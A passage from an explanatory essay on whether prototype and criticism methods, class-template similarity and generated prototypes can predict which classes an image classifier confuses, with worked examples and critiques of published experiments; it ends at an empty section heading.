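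Near-duplicates also make a sample smaller than it looks. Twenty photographs of four robins contain only four independent examples of a robin's plumage. If the network's errors depend on plumage, the upper limit on its error rate after zero errors is about 53%, the figure for four examples, rather than 14%, the figure for twenty.

Selecting each example for its own typicality tends to produce this fault. Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026), in *What Makes a Good Example?*, used invented creatures whose appearance changes gradually from one extreme to another. They represented the creatures using ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet, and applied different rules for choosing three of them. Picking the three most typical individuals gave creatures at 0.44, 0.5 and 0.55 of the way along the range, on average. Picking the set that leaves every creature close to at least one of the three gave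 positions of 0, 0.5 and 0.88.

People also spread out their examples when they can choose several. Qiu and colleagues asked 24 adults to pick examples for teaching someone a category. When they could pick only one, the midpoint was the most popular choice, but it made up only 26% of answers. When they could pick three, the two most extreme examples were farther apart than expected by chance, by 34% of the range, and the most popular set was the midpoint and both ends. The experiment did not test whether these sets helped anyone learn, but it suggests that most people would not choose three nearly identical prototypes to teach a category.

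### MMD-critic

In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) designed a method that discourages duplicate prototypes and adds criticisms to show what the prototypes leave out. One reason they give in their slides is that people tend to over-generalise, and they hope that seeing the minority as well as the majority will counteract this.

The method, MMD-critic, needs a *kernel*, a function $k(x,y)$ that measures the similarity of two examples. A common choice is $\exp(-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2)$, which is 1 for identical examples and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For $n$ examples $x_i$ and $m$ prototypes $z_j$, the squared *maximum mean discrepancy* is

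$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,z_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i,z_j)$$

The first term is the average similarity among all the examples, which does not depend on the choice of prototypes. The second term lowers the discrepancy when the prototypes resemble the data, and the third raises it when the prototypes resemble each other. MMD-critic starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds whichever example leaves the discrepancy lowest, until it has as many prototypes as the user specified.

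Suppose there are ten pictures of robins, eight on lawns and two in snow. Each picture has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.8 to others with the same background and 0.1 to those with the other background. A lawn robin alone gives a squared discrepancy of 0.236, lower than the 1.076 for a snow robin, so the method picks a lawn robin first. It then adds a second lawn robin, because two lawn robins give 0.136 and a mixed pair gives 0.206. The third pick is a snow robin, which lowers the discrepancy to 0.072, compared with 0.103 for a third lawn robin. Three pictures chosen at random would include no snow robin 47% of the time, but a user who asked the method for only two prototypes would never see one.

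To find criticisms, the method computes the *witness function*, which is an example's average similarity to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} k(x,x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} k(x,z_j)$$

Lloyd and Ghahramani (2015), in *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, had used this function to find where a statistical model most misrepresents its data. In MMD-critic the prototypes take the place of the model. With two lawn robins as prototypes, the function is 0.16 for a snow robin and −0.12 for a remaining lawn robin. A positive value means that the prototypes under-represent pictures of that kind, and a negative value that they over-represent them. MMD-critic ignores the sign and chooses the set $C$ of criticisms that maximises

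$$\sum_{x\in C}\lvert f(x)\rvert + \log\det K_C$$

where $K_C$ is the table of similarities among the criticisms. The second term is strongly negative when criticisms resemble one another, so that the method doesn't fill the display with copies of one odd picture. It again adds one example at a time. In the toy case it picks a snow robin and then, because the other snow robin would be too similar, an ordinary lawn robin. So a criticism isn't always a rare case, and a viewer who assumes that it is will be wrong here.

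A criticism need not be an error either. The method does not use the network's predictions, though it can use the network's embeddings to measure similarity. It may therefore select an unusual robin that the network labels correctly and omit a common kind that the network mislabels.

The one-at-a-time search is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible score, but only for certain kernels. Jitkrittum's (2017) slides about *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* list sufficient conditions. For 1,000 examples, these require the similarity between any two different examples to be below about a billionth of an example's similarity to itself. Under such a kernel, all sets of prototypes of a given size have almost the same score. The search may still work well with more useful kernels, but these conditions don't guarantee it.

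### Do criticisms help people?

Kim and colleagues tested the method on four people. Each question showed six related groups of animals, such as kinds of fox, and asked which group a new picture belonged to. Participants saw prototypes, prototypes with criticisms, a random selection of the same size, or all the images.

| Display | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
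| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random selection | 55% | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |

Each participant answered 18questions after practice, which gave about 18 answers for each display across the whole test. The advantage of adding criticisms is roughly two answers, or about one standard error. The advantage over a random selection is larger, at a little over two standard errors, but that estimate assumes the answers are independent, when they came from only four people. Kim and colleagues rightly called it a pilot study. A reviewer for NIPS 2016, which published the paper, also pointed out that randomly chosen criticisms might have worked just as well, and the test didn't include them.

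*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* reports a larger test of the same kind, with 1,600 valid answers across seven displays. Every display had six images per class, so adding three criticisms meant removing three prototypes. Answers were correct 53.2% of the time with MMD-critic's prototypes, 50.6% with its prototypes and criticisms, and 49.8% with random images. Each figure has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the differences are too small to show that MMD-critic did better than random selection.

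The paper's own method did somewhat better. It alters each image in small steps designed to make the network err. Its prototypes are the images that the network still labels correctly after ten steps, and its criticisms are those that the network gets wrong after one. The method scored 55.0% without criticisms and 57.1% with them, but even the higher score is only about 1.6 standard errors above the score for random images. The paper concludes that criticisms always help, yet scores fell when criticisms were added for two of the three methods. I don't think these experiments establish that criticisms help people, and both experiments asked people to sort pictures into classes rather than to predict a network's errors.

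Criticisms can still refute a rule that prototypes suggest. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) applied MMD-critic to planes from CIFAR. The survey found many criticisms with white backgrounds or unusual shapes, and inferred that most planes in the dataset are passenger planes in the sky. The criticisms prove that some planes are not in the sky, but give only a rough indication of how many, because the method selected them for being badly represented by the prototypes. Neither prototypes nor criticisms can show whether a classifier relies on the sky, which the survey describes as important for the plane class.

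### What later methods changed

*Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017) introduced ProtoDash, an early successor that gives each prototype a weight. In the toy case, a lawn robin weighted 0.8 and a snow robin weighted 0.2 give a squared discrepancy of 0.116, lower than the 0.136 for two equally weighted lawn robins. Weighting thus allows a smaller display to include a minority, provided that the viewer takes the weights into account.

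Chanda, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *UniPROT*, argue that people find weighted prototypes hard to interpret and that minority classes tend to get low weights and poor prototypes. Their method makes every prototype represent an equal share of the data. It measures fit by *optimal transport*, the least total distance those shares must be moved to reproduce the data. They tested it on skewed image collections, including handwritten digits in which two classes made up only 3% or 5% each. A classifier that gave each image the label of its nearest prototype did better on the minority classes with these prototypes than with those from k-medoids, a standard clustering method. However, with ten prototypes, each represents 10% of the data, so a 3% subgroup is not guaranteed its own prototype.

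Eckert, Ceyhan and Schenck (2025), in *Prototype Selection Using Topological Data Analysis*, keep examples near the boundary between classes as well as typical ones. This should be better for finding confusions than a method that discards borderline cases. On fifteen datasets, the selections from their main method were more consistent than those from any of seven older methods when the training data changed slightly, but it gave the best classification results in only 11% of comparisons. It also preserves the proportions of the classes, so rare classes remain rare among the prototypes.

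*Alike Parts* (2026) adds agreement in feature importance to the usual distance measure, so two examples are close only if they have similar values and the model relies on similar features for both. The prototypes therefore carry some information about the model as well as the data, whereas MMD-critic on raw pixels uses only the data.

In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested whether selecting examples works better than choosing them at random. They studied methods that explain a language model's output by showing the training texts estimated to have influenced it most. For each output, they computed a gradient, the direction in which training on that output would change the model's weights, and measured how well a weighted average of the selected texts' gradients could reproduce the output's gradient. Ten texts chosen by one common estimate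 of influence gave a squared error about 190 times as large as using no texts, compared with 1.8 times as large for ten random texts.

Highly influential texts are often outliers that affect many outputs, and several may be near-duplicates. Schoenegger and Roth therefore tried a rule that also rewards covering different kinds of text. It cut the error by about half, but the error was still far higher than with random texts. The rule worked much better when the initial ranking used shared words instead of estimated influence, reducing an already small error to about a sixth of its previous size. Part of the gap may come from the score, because the weights must add up to one, which makes texts with very large gradients overshoot. Even so, nobody should assume that selection has helped without comparing the selected display with a random one of the same size.

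## Measurements: do similar classes get confused?

Image classifiers confuse similar classes more often than dissimilar ones, but similarity inside the network is only a moderately good guide to which pairs they confuse. *Topological Neural Collapse* reports a rank correlation of about 0.47 between its own measure of how close two classes are and how often the network confuses them. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. If both quantities follow bell curves, 0.47 means that, of two randomly chosen pairs of classes, the closer pair has about a 66% chance of being the one confused more often, compared with 50% if closeness and confusion were unrelated.

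### Comparing templates with errors

Filus and colleagues tested whether a network's errors can be inferred from its weights. They trained eight networks on Mini-ImageNet, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes with 100 test images each. The networks ranged from MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, to ViT-B, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. For each network they made two tables of class similarities, one with the cosines between templates, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and one with the row-normalised confusion rates, averaged over the two directions for each pair of classes.

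With 100 classes there are 4,950 pairs, so Filus and colleagues keep only the strongest links. They treat each table as a *similarity graph*, in which each class is a point and the line, or edge, between two classes is weighted by their similarity. A clustering algorithm divides the classes into communities. Within each community, the researchers go through the edges from strongest to weakest and keep each one unless it would close a loop. The result is a *maximum spanning tree*, which connects all the community's classes with as few edges as possible and the greatest total similarity.

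The *compliance ratio* is the share of the edges in a source graph $s$ that also appear in a target graph $t$:

$$\text{compliance}(s,t) = \frac{|E_s \cap E_t|}{|E_s|}$$

If the source is the template graph and the target is the error graph, compliance is the share of similarities that lead to confusions. Swapping the two graphs gives the share of confusions that similarities explain. A looser version, *extended compliance*, also counts a source edge if any chain of edges in the target graph connects its two classes.

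Suppose the templates link brambling with robin, robin with goldfinch, and tench with goldfish. The network confuses brambling with robin and brambling with goldfinch, but never tench with goldfish.

| Ratio | Strict | Extended |
|---|---|---|
| Similarities that lead to confusions | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Confusions explained by similarities | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Only the edge between brambling and robin appears in both graphs. The extended version also accepts robin and goldfinch, because the errors connect them through brambling, and it accepts brambling and goldfinch, because the templates connect them through robin.

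These ratios depend heavily on the clustering. Without it, each graph is normally a single tree with 99 edges. The two strict ratios are then equal, since both divide the number of shared edges by 99. The extended ratios are both 100%, whatever errors the network makes, because a single tree connects all the classes. Two random trees on 100 classes would share about two edges, so the strict ratio would be about 2% by chance.

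A tree can also omit an important pair. If brambling, robin and goldfinch are all very similar, the tree drops the weakest of the three links between them, even if it is stronger than any link between two fish.

Filus and colleagues report that compliance is higher in networks with greater *semantic depth*. They measure this depth by finding the most specific WordNet category that contains both classes in each linked pair. Two breeds of dog share the category "dog", which is 14 levels down, while a golden retriever and a coral reef share only "object", at level 3. The average depth was mostly between 7 and 8 for the networks and between 8 and 9 for graphs built from WordNet itself.

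The paper says depth and compliance are proportional, but it gives the compliance values only in plots. The table of depths also probably contains a copying error. The rows for ResNet152 and ViT-B are identical in all five columns, including the number of communities, although the two networks have very different designs. The rows for EfficientNetV2 and MaxViT differ in only one cell. If these are mistakes, the trend is based on fewer than eight independent networks.

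The differences in depth are also small, and the networks' order depends on the clustering algorithm. With Louvain, their values range from 7.32 to 7.70 and MobileNetV2 has the lowest, but with Affinity Propagation it has the highest. This is weak evidence that depth makes a network's errors more predictable.

### How many of the closest pairs does a network confuse?

An earlier test gives clearer numbers. Tian, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors*, present DeepInspect, a tool for someone who has a trained network but no labelled images. It runs the network on unlabelled images and groups them by the label the network gives them. For each class $a$ and each neuron $N_i$, it calculates the share of images in the group that activate the neuron above a threshold of 0.5. The distance between two classes is then

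$$\Delta(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_i \big(P(N_i\mid a) - P(N_i\mid b)\big)^2}$$

For example, suppose a network has only two neurons. Robins activate them 90% and 20% of the time, bramblings 80% and 30%, and tench 10% and 70%. The distance from robin to brambling is 0.14, and from robin to tench it is 0.94.

DeepInspect flags a pair if its distance is more than one standard deviation below the average for all pairs. Tian and colleagues checked the flagged pairs against labelled test images. They counted a pair as confused if its error rate, averaged over both directions, was more than one standard deviation above the average. They also tried ranking pairs by the distance between their class templates, and picking pairs at random. The table shows the *precision*, the share of flagged pairs that the network confused, for two networks that assign one label to each image.

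| Method | CIFAR-100, default cut-off | CIFAR-100, closest 1% | ImageNet, default cut-off | ImageNet, closest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron activations | 26.1% | 79.6% | 5.4% | 21.5% |
| Class templates | 15.5% | 44.9% | 4.9% | 31.9% |
| Random pairs | 5.7% | 4.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The average precision reported in the paper's abstract, 72.6%, is much higher than most of these figures. It covers only the closest 1% of pairs, in five of the eight settings. Three of those five use networks that can give an image several labels, for which "confusion" means something different. Such a network might correctly detect a keyboard but also report a mouse that isn't there. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, all of the closest 1% of pairs showed this kind of error. With the default cut-off, the average precision over all eight settings is about 36%.

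Precision was much lower on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, mostly because confused pairs are rarer there (1.3% of all pairs, compared with 5.8%). At the default cut-off, neuron activations were about 4.5 times as precise as random selection on CIFAR-100 and about 4.2 times as precise on ImageNet. Tian and colleagues suggest a different explanation for the drop, that ImageNet's complexity makes the network's representation of its classes less accurate.

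Someone with limited time can usefully start with the 1% of ImageNet class pairs whose templates are closest, which is about 5,000 pairs. Nearly a third of these were confused, about 24 times the rate for random pairs, but they included only a quarter of all the confused pairs. The default cut-off for neuron activations identified 62% of all the confused pairs, but it also flagged nearly 70,000 pairs that were not confused.

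Some of those false alarms may be real confusions that didn't show up in the test images. If the test used the standard 50 pictures per class, a single wrong label was probably enough to count a pair as confused, so the result for many pairs depended on chance.

The rank correlation between distance and confusion was −0.55 on COCO and −0.86 for a small network trained on CIFAR-10. The correlations are negative because closer classes tend to be confused more often. By the same conversion as before, if two pairs of classes were picked at random, the closer pair would be the more often confused one in 69% of cases on COCO and 84% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result is based on only 45 pairs, since the dataset has ten classes.

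Some confusions recur in different networks. Tian and colleagues flagged the same pairs of classes in three networks of different sizes, all trained on CIFAR-10 to resist small malicious changes to images: cats and dogs, birds and deer, and cars and trucks. They infer that the training data causes these confusions.

They also tried to repair some confusions in the COCO network by adding 105 pictures that showed objects from the flagged pairs separately. After retraining, the confusion score fell from 0.23 to 0.16 for baseball bats and gloves, and from 0.14 to 0.10 for refrigerators and ovens. They call these results preliminary. To show that the pictures caused the improvement, they would also need to retrain the network without the new pictures, because two training runs can differ by chance.

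### Similarity measures that already contain the errors

DeepInspect's measure is slightly circular because its distances partly reflect the errors they are meant to predict. When a network labels some cellos as violins, those cellos' activations are included in the violin average and pull it towards the cello average. Template distances avoid this problem because they don't depend on the test images.

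The problem is more serious in Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues' *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix* (2024). They trained a small network to read handwritten digits, with 98.5% accuracy on ordinary test images. They then distorted the 10,000 test images in 12 ways, such as blur, fog and noise, each at ten strengths, for a total of 1.21 million images including the originals. The network's average accuracy fell from 97.6% at the weakest distortion to 48.8% at the strongest.

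Their measure starts from the ten probabilities that the network outputs for each image. They average these outputs over the correctly classified training images of each digit and adjust the averages slightly with a clustering algorithm. For a true digit $y$ and a rival $c$, they then find the smallest distance $D_{yc}$ between the output for any test image of $y$ and the average output for $c$. The misclassification likelihood is

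$$L_{yc} = \frac{1/D_{yc}}{\sum_{k\neq y} 1/D_{yk}}$$

An output close to the average output for 7 gives most of the probability to 7, so the network has already labelled that image a 7. The measure mostly describes errors the network has made, rather than predicting them from a separate measure of similarity.

$L_{yc}$ is also a poor estimate of how often an error happens. There are about 121,000 images of each digit, but each value of $D_{yc}$ depends on only one of them. If the closest image of a 9 lies 0.001 from the average 7 and 0.01 from the average 4, the formula makes 7 ten times as likely as 4, even if the network classifies 9s as 4s more often. The likelihoods for each digit also add up to one however often the network misclassifies that digit.

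Sikar and colleagues found that their likelihood matrix partly agreed with the ordinary confusion matrix, for example in showing a high likelihood of reading 7 as 2. However, their matrix did not show a high likelihood of reading 9 as 7, the most frequent error on the undistorted test images. The distortions may explain part of this discrepancy, because they can create errors that are rare on clean images.

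Erbani and colleagues compare confusion matrices with the overlap between groups of embeddings. They compress the embeddings to ten dimensions and divide that space into boxes. For each pair of classes $i$ and $j$, they take the images whose true class is $i$ and the images that the network labels as $j$. They count both groups in each box and add up the smaller counts across all boxes. When they weight the images to match row normalisation, the overlaps closely resemble the row-normalised confusion matrix.

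This resemblance is partly built in, because an image of class $i$ that the network labels as $j$ belongs to both groups. If every box held only one image, the overlaps would equal the confusion matrix exactly, however the classes were arranged. Boxes that hold several images add some information about which classes lie close together, but the result is still weaker evidence that closeness leads to errors than a comparison with templates or with class means from other images.

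### How the agreement changes during training

The agreement between similarity and errors changes during training. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Filus and Żarski (2025) tracked six networks as they trained on Mini-ImageNet. At intervals, they compared the template cosines with the confusion matrix across all pairs of classes, not just the strongest links. The agreement rose quickly, peaked after about 25 epochs (passes through the training images), then declined and levelled off. The pattern was much the same for networks trained on CIFAR-100.

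Early in training, many errors have little to do with similarity because the network assigns images of all kinds to a few classes. Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues found in *The Confusion is Real* (2026) that after one epoch on CIFAR-100, a ResNet-50 most often predicted "computer keyboard", "sea" and "possum". When they changed the order of the training images but kept the same initial weights, "road" and "bear" replaced "sea" and "possum" among the most frequent predictions. An early confusion matrix can therefore depend on the order of the training images.

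Even at that stage, the network's errors tended to stay within two broad groups, natural and man-made things, and they did so more as training continued. CIFAR-100's 20 official groups of classes matched the errors much less well, partly because they divide mammals among several groups. A person's categories may therefore predict coarse patterns of error reasonably well but fail to predict finer ones.

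The templates also change during training. Filus and Żarski report that the cosines between each class and its most similar classes peaked at about epoch 15 in convolutional networks and about epoch 40 in transformers. They then fell, as expected from the tendency towards equal spacing in neural collapse.

Part of the later decline in agreement comes from how Filus and Żarski measure it. They treat each table as a list of numbers and take the cosine between the lists. Suppose there are four pairs of classes, with template similarities of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. If the confusion rates, after rescaling, are also 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the agreement is 1. If the network then stops making errors on the last three pairs, the rates become 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the agreement falls to 0.76, even though all the remaining errors are between the two most similar classes.

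A rank-based score avoids this problem. For each wrong answer, Filus and Żarski list the other classes from most to least similar to the true one, and find the position of the class that the network chose. With $C$ classes, the score is

$$1 - \frac{\text{average position}}{C-1}$$

Random errors would score about 0.5, and a score near 1 means that the network almost always mistakes a class for one of those most similar to it. With classes ranked by template similarity, the score for errors rose, peaked and then fell slightly, so the decline isn't only an effect of having fewer errors. With classes ranked by WordNet similarity instead, the score settled at about 0.75, which puts the average wrong answer about a quarter of the way down the list.

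The errors that remain late in training seem to involve more unusual pictures. In Filus and Żarski's examples from MobileNetV2, the network labelled a clear picture of a missile as a dalmatian at epoch 5. At epoch 50, it labelled a golden retriever as a saluki, another breed of dog, and parallel bars as a horizontal bar. At epoch 299, it labelled a retriever inside a plastic box as a dome, and a tiny ant on a colourful flower as a jellyfish. These are a few hand-picked images, so they don't show how common each type of error was.

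Filus and Żarski also compared the average embedding of the misclassified images with the average for the whole class. Between epochs 7 and 299, the cosine similarity fell from 0.984 to 0.859 for training images and from 0.983 to 0.954 for test images. This suggests that the later errors involve less typical images. However, an average over fewer images is noisier, which lowers the cosine similarity even if the images are no less typical. The network made few errors on training images by the end, so the smaller fall on test images is probably more reliable.

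Comparing prototypes may therefore work less well as the network improves. Someone who sees a typical retriever and a typical dome has no reason to expect the network to confuse the two classes when a dog is in a box.

The relationship can also fail in a network that has learned very little. Filus and Żarski trained a transformer with far too high a learning rate, and its accuracy stayed very low. Its wrong answers were, on average, about halfway down the similarity list, as random errors would be.

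Some of the successful networks had similar accuracy but differed in how well their errors matched their templates. Good agreement in one network therefore does not guarantee good agreement in another, even if both perform equally well on the test set.

The choice between templates and class means seems to matter less. For MobileNetV2, the table of template similarities agreed with the table for class means at 0.95 early in training and at 0.92 to 0.93 by the end. These scores overstate the agreement because all the numbers in the tables are positive. Two unrelated tables with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would score 0.75.

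### Unbalanced classes

Unbalanced training data also distorts the comparison, because it inflates the columns of common classes. Erbani and colleagues correct for this by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns, a procedure called *bi-normalisation*. In the invented confusion matrix from the first section, once each row is divided by its total, the columns for brambling, robin and tench add up to 1.09, 0.90 and 1.01, so the network predicts "brambling" more often than it would if its predictions were balanced. Dividing each column by its total means the rows no longer add up to 1, so the procedure repeats.

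| Step | Bramblings labelled as robins | Robins labelled as bramblings |
|---|---|---|
| Rows rescaled | 15.0% | 24.0% |
| Columns rescaled | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| Rows rescaled again | 17.6% | 20.7% |
| Columns rescaled again | 18.3% | 20.1% |
| After many repetitions | about 19% | about 19% |

The final table is the closest to the original among tables with equal row and column totals, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Multiplying a row or column of the original by a constant does not change the result, so bi-normalisation would remove the imbalance completely if unbalanced training only multiplied each column by a constant.

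In practice, unbalanced training can move the decision boundary, which has a slightly different effect. In the earlier example, the two class means were 4 apart with a spread of 1, and a boundary halfway between them gave error rates of 2.3%. If extra training pictures of bramblings push the boundary half a unit towards the robins, the network labels 0.6% of bramblings as robins and 6.7% of robins as bramblings. Bi-normalisation changes both figures to 2.1%, close to the balanced rate.

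But the method can also erase a real difference. In the earlier example of a tight class and a wide one, the error rates were 2.3% and 15.9% even though the boundary was halfway between the means. Bi-normalisation changes both to about 6%, because with two classes it always makes the error rates equal. With more classes, the two error rates for a given pair can still differ, but the total errors out of each class must equal the total errors into it. A bi-normalised matrix therefore can't show that a network mistakes robins for other classes more often than it mistakes other classes for robins.

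Erbani and colleagues found that the method recovered balanced matrices best, but all four of their datasets had only ten classes. They also kept the networks inaccurate so that there would be many errors to compare, stopping training after ten epochs or at 60% accuracy and randomly rotating the digit and clothing images. An accurate network with 1,000 classes would have a confusion matrix full of zeros, and rescaling can't recover confusions that never occurred on the test images.

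### Which way the errors go

A classifier can mistake one class for a similar one much more often than the reverse. In Fashion-MNIST, which has equal numbers of each kind of clothing, a network labelled 104 shirts as T-shirts and 62 T-shirts as shirts. If both errors were equally likely, the counts would typically differ by about 13, so a difference of 42 is unlikely to be chance. A classifier that had learned handwritten digits from only a few examples labelled 152 twos as threes and 28 threes as twos.

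Most of the comparisons between similarity and errors hide this. Filus and colleagues and Tian and colleagues both average the errors in the two directions before comparing them with similarity. Good agreement with averaged errors is therefore evidence only about which pairs a network confuses.

Fröhlich and colleagues keep the two directions of confusion separate. Their method, GRAPHIC, trains a linear classifier on the output of a layer inside the network to reproduce the network's final predictions. They test this classifier on new images and draw its confusion matrix as a graph with arrows. Repeating this for several layers shows which classes are still hard to separate at each one.

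In an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, many flatfish were labelled as men, but there were no comparable errors in the other direction. This is because many of the flatfish photographs show a man holding up his catch, while few photographs of men contain a flatfish.

The error doesn't come from a resemblance between flatfish and men, and a viewer who compared a close-up of a flatfish with a portrait of a man would have no reason to expect it. The link between the two classes was most noticeable in an early layer, so it is better evidence about how the network processes these pictures than about how often its final answer is wrong.

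### Shared backgrounds and colours

A network can also represent two classes similarly because their objects have similar surroundings. Filus and colleagues found that one network's templates linked coral reefs with the rock beauty, a fish that lives on them, and that another's linked "robin" with "stage". They suggest that the robin and stage pictures share a background of sky, and that some musical instruments look like the branches on which robins perch. They look for such explanations by displaying the training images of each class whose embeddings are most and least similar to the other class's template, which produces plausible guesses but doesn't test them.

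Fröhlich and colleagues tested whether leaf colour helped explain why the network often confused maples and oaks. They had noticed that many of the maples had red or yellow autumn leaves, while most of the oaks were green, so they recoloured the leaves in five pictures of each tree. Three of the maples had been red, orange or yellow, and the network stopped labelling them as maples once they were green. The network had labelled one of the two green maples as an oak, but labelled it correctly in autumn colours. When the five oaks were given autumn colours, the network switched its label to "maple" for two of them and gave "maple" a higher probability for the other three.

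Changing only the leaf colour in a picture gives much stronger evidence than noticing that two classes share a feature. Ten pictures are enough to show that leaf colour can change the network's answer, but too few to estimate how many of its errors on maples and oaks are due to colour. In this dataset, leaf colour is a spurious cue, because an oak can turn red and a maple is green for much of the year.

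### Ambiguous labels

Some of the errors in a confusion matrix come from overlapping classes or wrong labels rather than from the network. In Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, Fröhlich and colleagues found that a network often labelled convertibles as sports cars, but many of the dataset's sports cars are convertibles. The network also confused tabby cats with Egyptian cats, but "tabby" is a coat pattern rather than a breed, and many of the Egyptian cats have it. Filus and Żarski found a picture of an ordinary frying pan labelled "wok", so when the network called it a frying pan, this counted as a mistake.

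Ambiguous labels probably make similarity look like a better predictor of errors than it is. People who label pictures are more likely to mix up a wok and a frying pan than a wok and a dalmatian. So when a network correctly classifies a mislabelled picture, the confusion matrix usually records an error between two similar classes.

To see how ambiguous some labels are, Fröhlich and colleagues asked 31 people to label CIFAR-100 images from five classes that the network often confused: "man", "woman", "boy", "girl" and "baby". The images are only 32 pixels wide, and some show a man or woman holding a baby. It is also unclear at what age a baby becomes a boy or a girl.

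The participants made fewer errors than the network, but the pattern was similar. Both had trouble separating boys, girls and babies. The network mislabelled women as girls and girls as women, while people labelled many girls as women but far fewer women as girls. Fröhlich and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the network may have learned to associate "woman" with bikinis, which many women in the dataset wear, and so mislabels some who are fully clothed.

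Repeated images made up about a third of the study's questions. Participants gave the same answer both times in 83% of cases. For one picture of a boy, 71% of them changed their answer, and the share who chose "boy" rose from 42% to 61%. Careless clicks explain little of this inconsistency, because participants identified at most two such slips per 100 images.

If people change their own answers when they see a picture again, a network's "wrong" answer to it is little evidence of how good the network is. But ambiguity can't explain all of the network's errors on these classes, because people saw the same small pictures and matched the official labels more often than the network did.

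## Predicting errors by looking at generated prototypes

Researchers have correctly predicted a few errors of image classifiers by looking at generated images, but the published tests are small and cover few classes. Predicting errors this way is harder than ranking pairs of classes by the similarity of their templates, because a person has to judge by eye which features matter to the network. Tagade and Rumbelow made two such predictions from one pair of generated prototypes, for the ImageNet classes "academic gown" and "mortarboard" (the flat, square cap that graduates wear).

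### How Prototype Generation makes an image

The Prototype Generation method begins with a square of random pixels. An optimiser first adjusts the pixels until the network gives every class roughly the same score. Otherwise the random image might happen to score higher for one class, and the finished prototype could keep traces of that class.

The optimiser then takes 512 steps to raise the logit of the chosen class. In outline, it minimises

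$$L(x) = -z_c(T(x)) + \lambda\,L_{\text{hf}}(x)$$

where $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$. $T$ is a random transformation that rotates the image by up to 180 degrees, rescales it by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, and shifts it by up to half its width and height. The high-frequency penalty $L_{\text{hf}}$ grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

Without the transformations and the penalty, the optimiser tends to find noise that gives a very high logit but shows nothing recognisable. Such noise usually depends on exact pixel positions, so rotating or resizing the image removes its effect. A large feature such as a sleeve or a face still raises the logit after these changes.

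Tagade and Rumbelow chose the transformations by trying 125 combinations on the goldfish class and keeping the one that made the network's activations most similar to those for real goldfish. The best combination scored 0.564 and the fifth best 0.560, although one allowed rotations of up to 180 degrees and the other only 30. These settings affect how a prototype looks, so images that a viewer might interpret differently can get nearly the same score.

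### Does the network process these images like photographs?

A generated prototype is a poor guide to a network's behaviour if the network processes it quite differently from photographs. To check whether it does, Tagade and Rumbelow recorded the activations in every layer for prototypes of 11 randomly chosen classes. They used a rank correlation to compare each prototype's activations with the average for 100 photographs of the same class.

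| Image compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated prototype | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photograph of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photograph of another class | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The new prototypes clearly improve on those from an earlier, widely used method. For three classes in ResNet-18, the earlier method's images scored between 0.22 and 0.33, below the typical score for a photograph of the wrong class. The new prototypes scored between 0.53 and 0.61 for the same classes.

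But a prototype can score 0.54 without being more natural than a photograph, because averaging 100 photographs removes most of what is peculiar to each, and an image with few peculiarities can be closer to the average than any real picture. Photographs of the wrong class already score 0.41, so much of the correlation reflects what the network does with any photograph. The 11 classes also didn't include academic gowns or mortarboards, so these scores don't cover the two images behind the predictions.

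Even a prototype that perfectly matched the class average would reveal little about the atypical pictures that seem to cause many of a well-trained network's remaining errors.

### The gown and the mortarboard

The light-skinned face in the academic gown prototype led Tagade and Rumbelow to predict that ResNet-18 would recognise gowns more accurately on lighter-skinned people. They collected 50 photographs from the internet of lighter-skinned people in gowns and 50 of darker-skinned people in gowns, and tried to keep the two sets similar in quality, setting and size.

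The generated mortarboard had a much fainter face. They therefore predicted that the network would tend to mistake a mortarboard for a gown when the picture also showed a face. To test this, they compared pictures of mortarboards with and without faces, and made sure that no gowns were visible in the pictures with faces.

| Photographs | Accuracy | Average probability of "academic gown" | Average probability of "mortarboard" |
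|---|---|---|---|
| Gowns, lighter-skinned people | 72.5% | 0.62 | not reported |
| Gowns, darker-skinned people | 60% | 0.54 | not reported |
| Mortarboards without a face | 92.3% | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Mortarboards with a face | 70.5% | 0.25 | 0.67 |

Both differences went in the predicted direction. Tagade and Rumbelow also found that lighter-skinned people were over-represented in ImageNet's training pictures of gowns, which would explain the face in the prototype.

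The mortarboard prediction doesn't rely on the two prototypes looking alike. It relies on a difference between them, and it therefore has a direction, which a symmetric similarity score can't provide. If adding a face to a picture changes its embedding by $u$, the gown logit minus the mortarboard logit changes by

$$(w_{\text{gown}} - w_{\text{mortarboard}})\cdot u$$

The strong face in one prototype and the faint face in the other suggest that this number is positive. But they don't show how large it is, or how close mortarboard photographs already are to the boundary, so we can't use them to predict the error rate.

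### Could the differences be due to chance?

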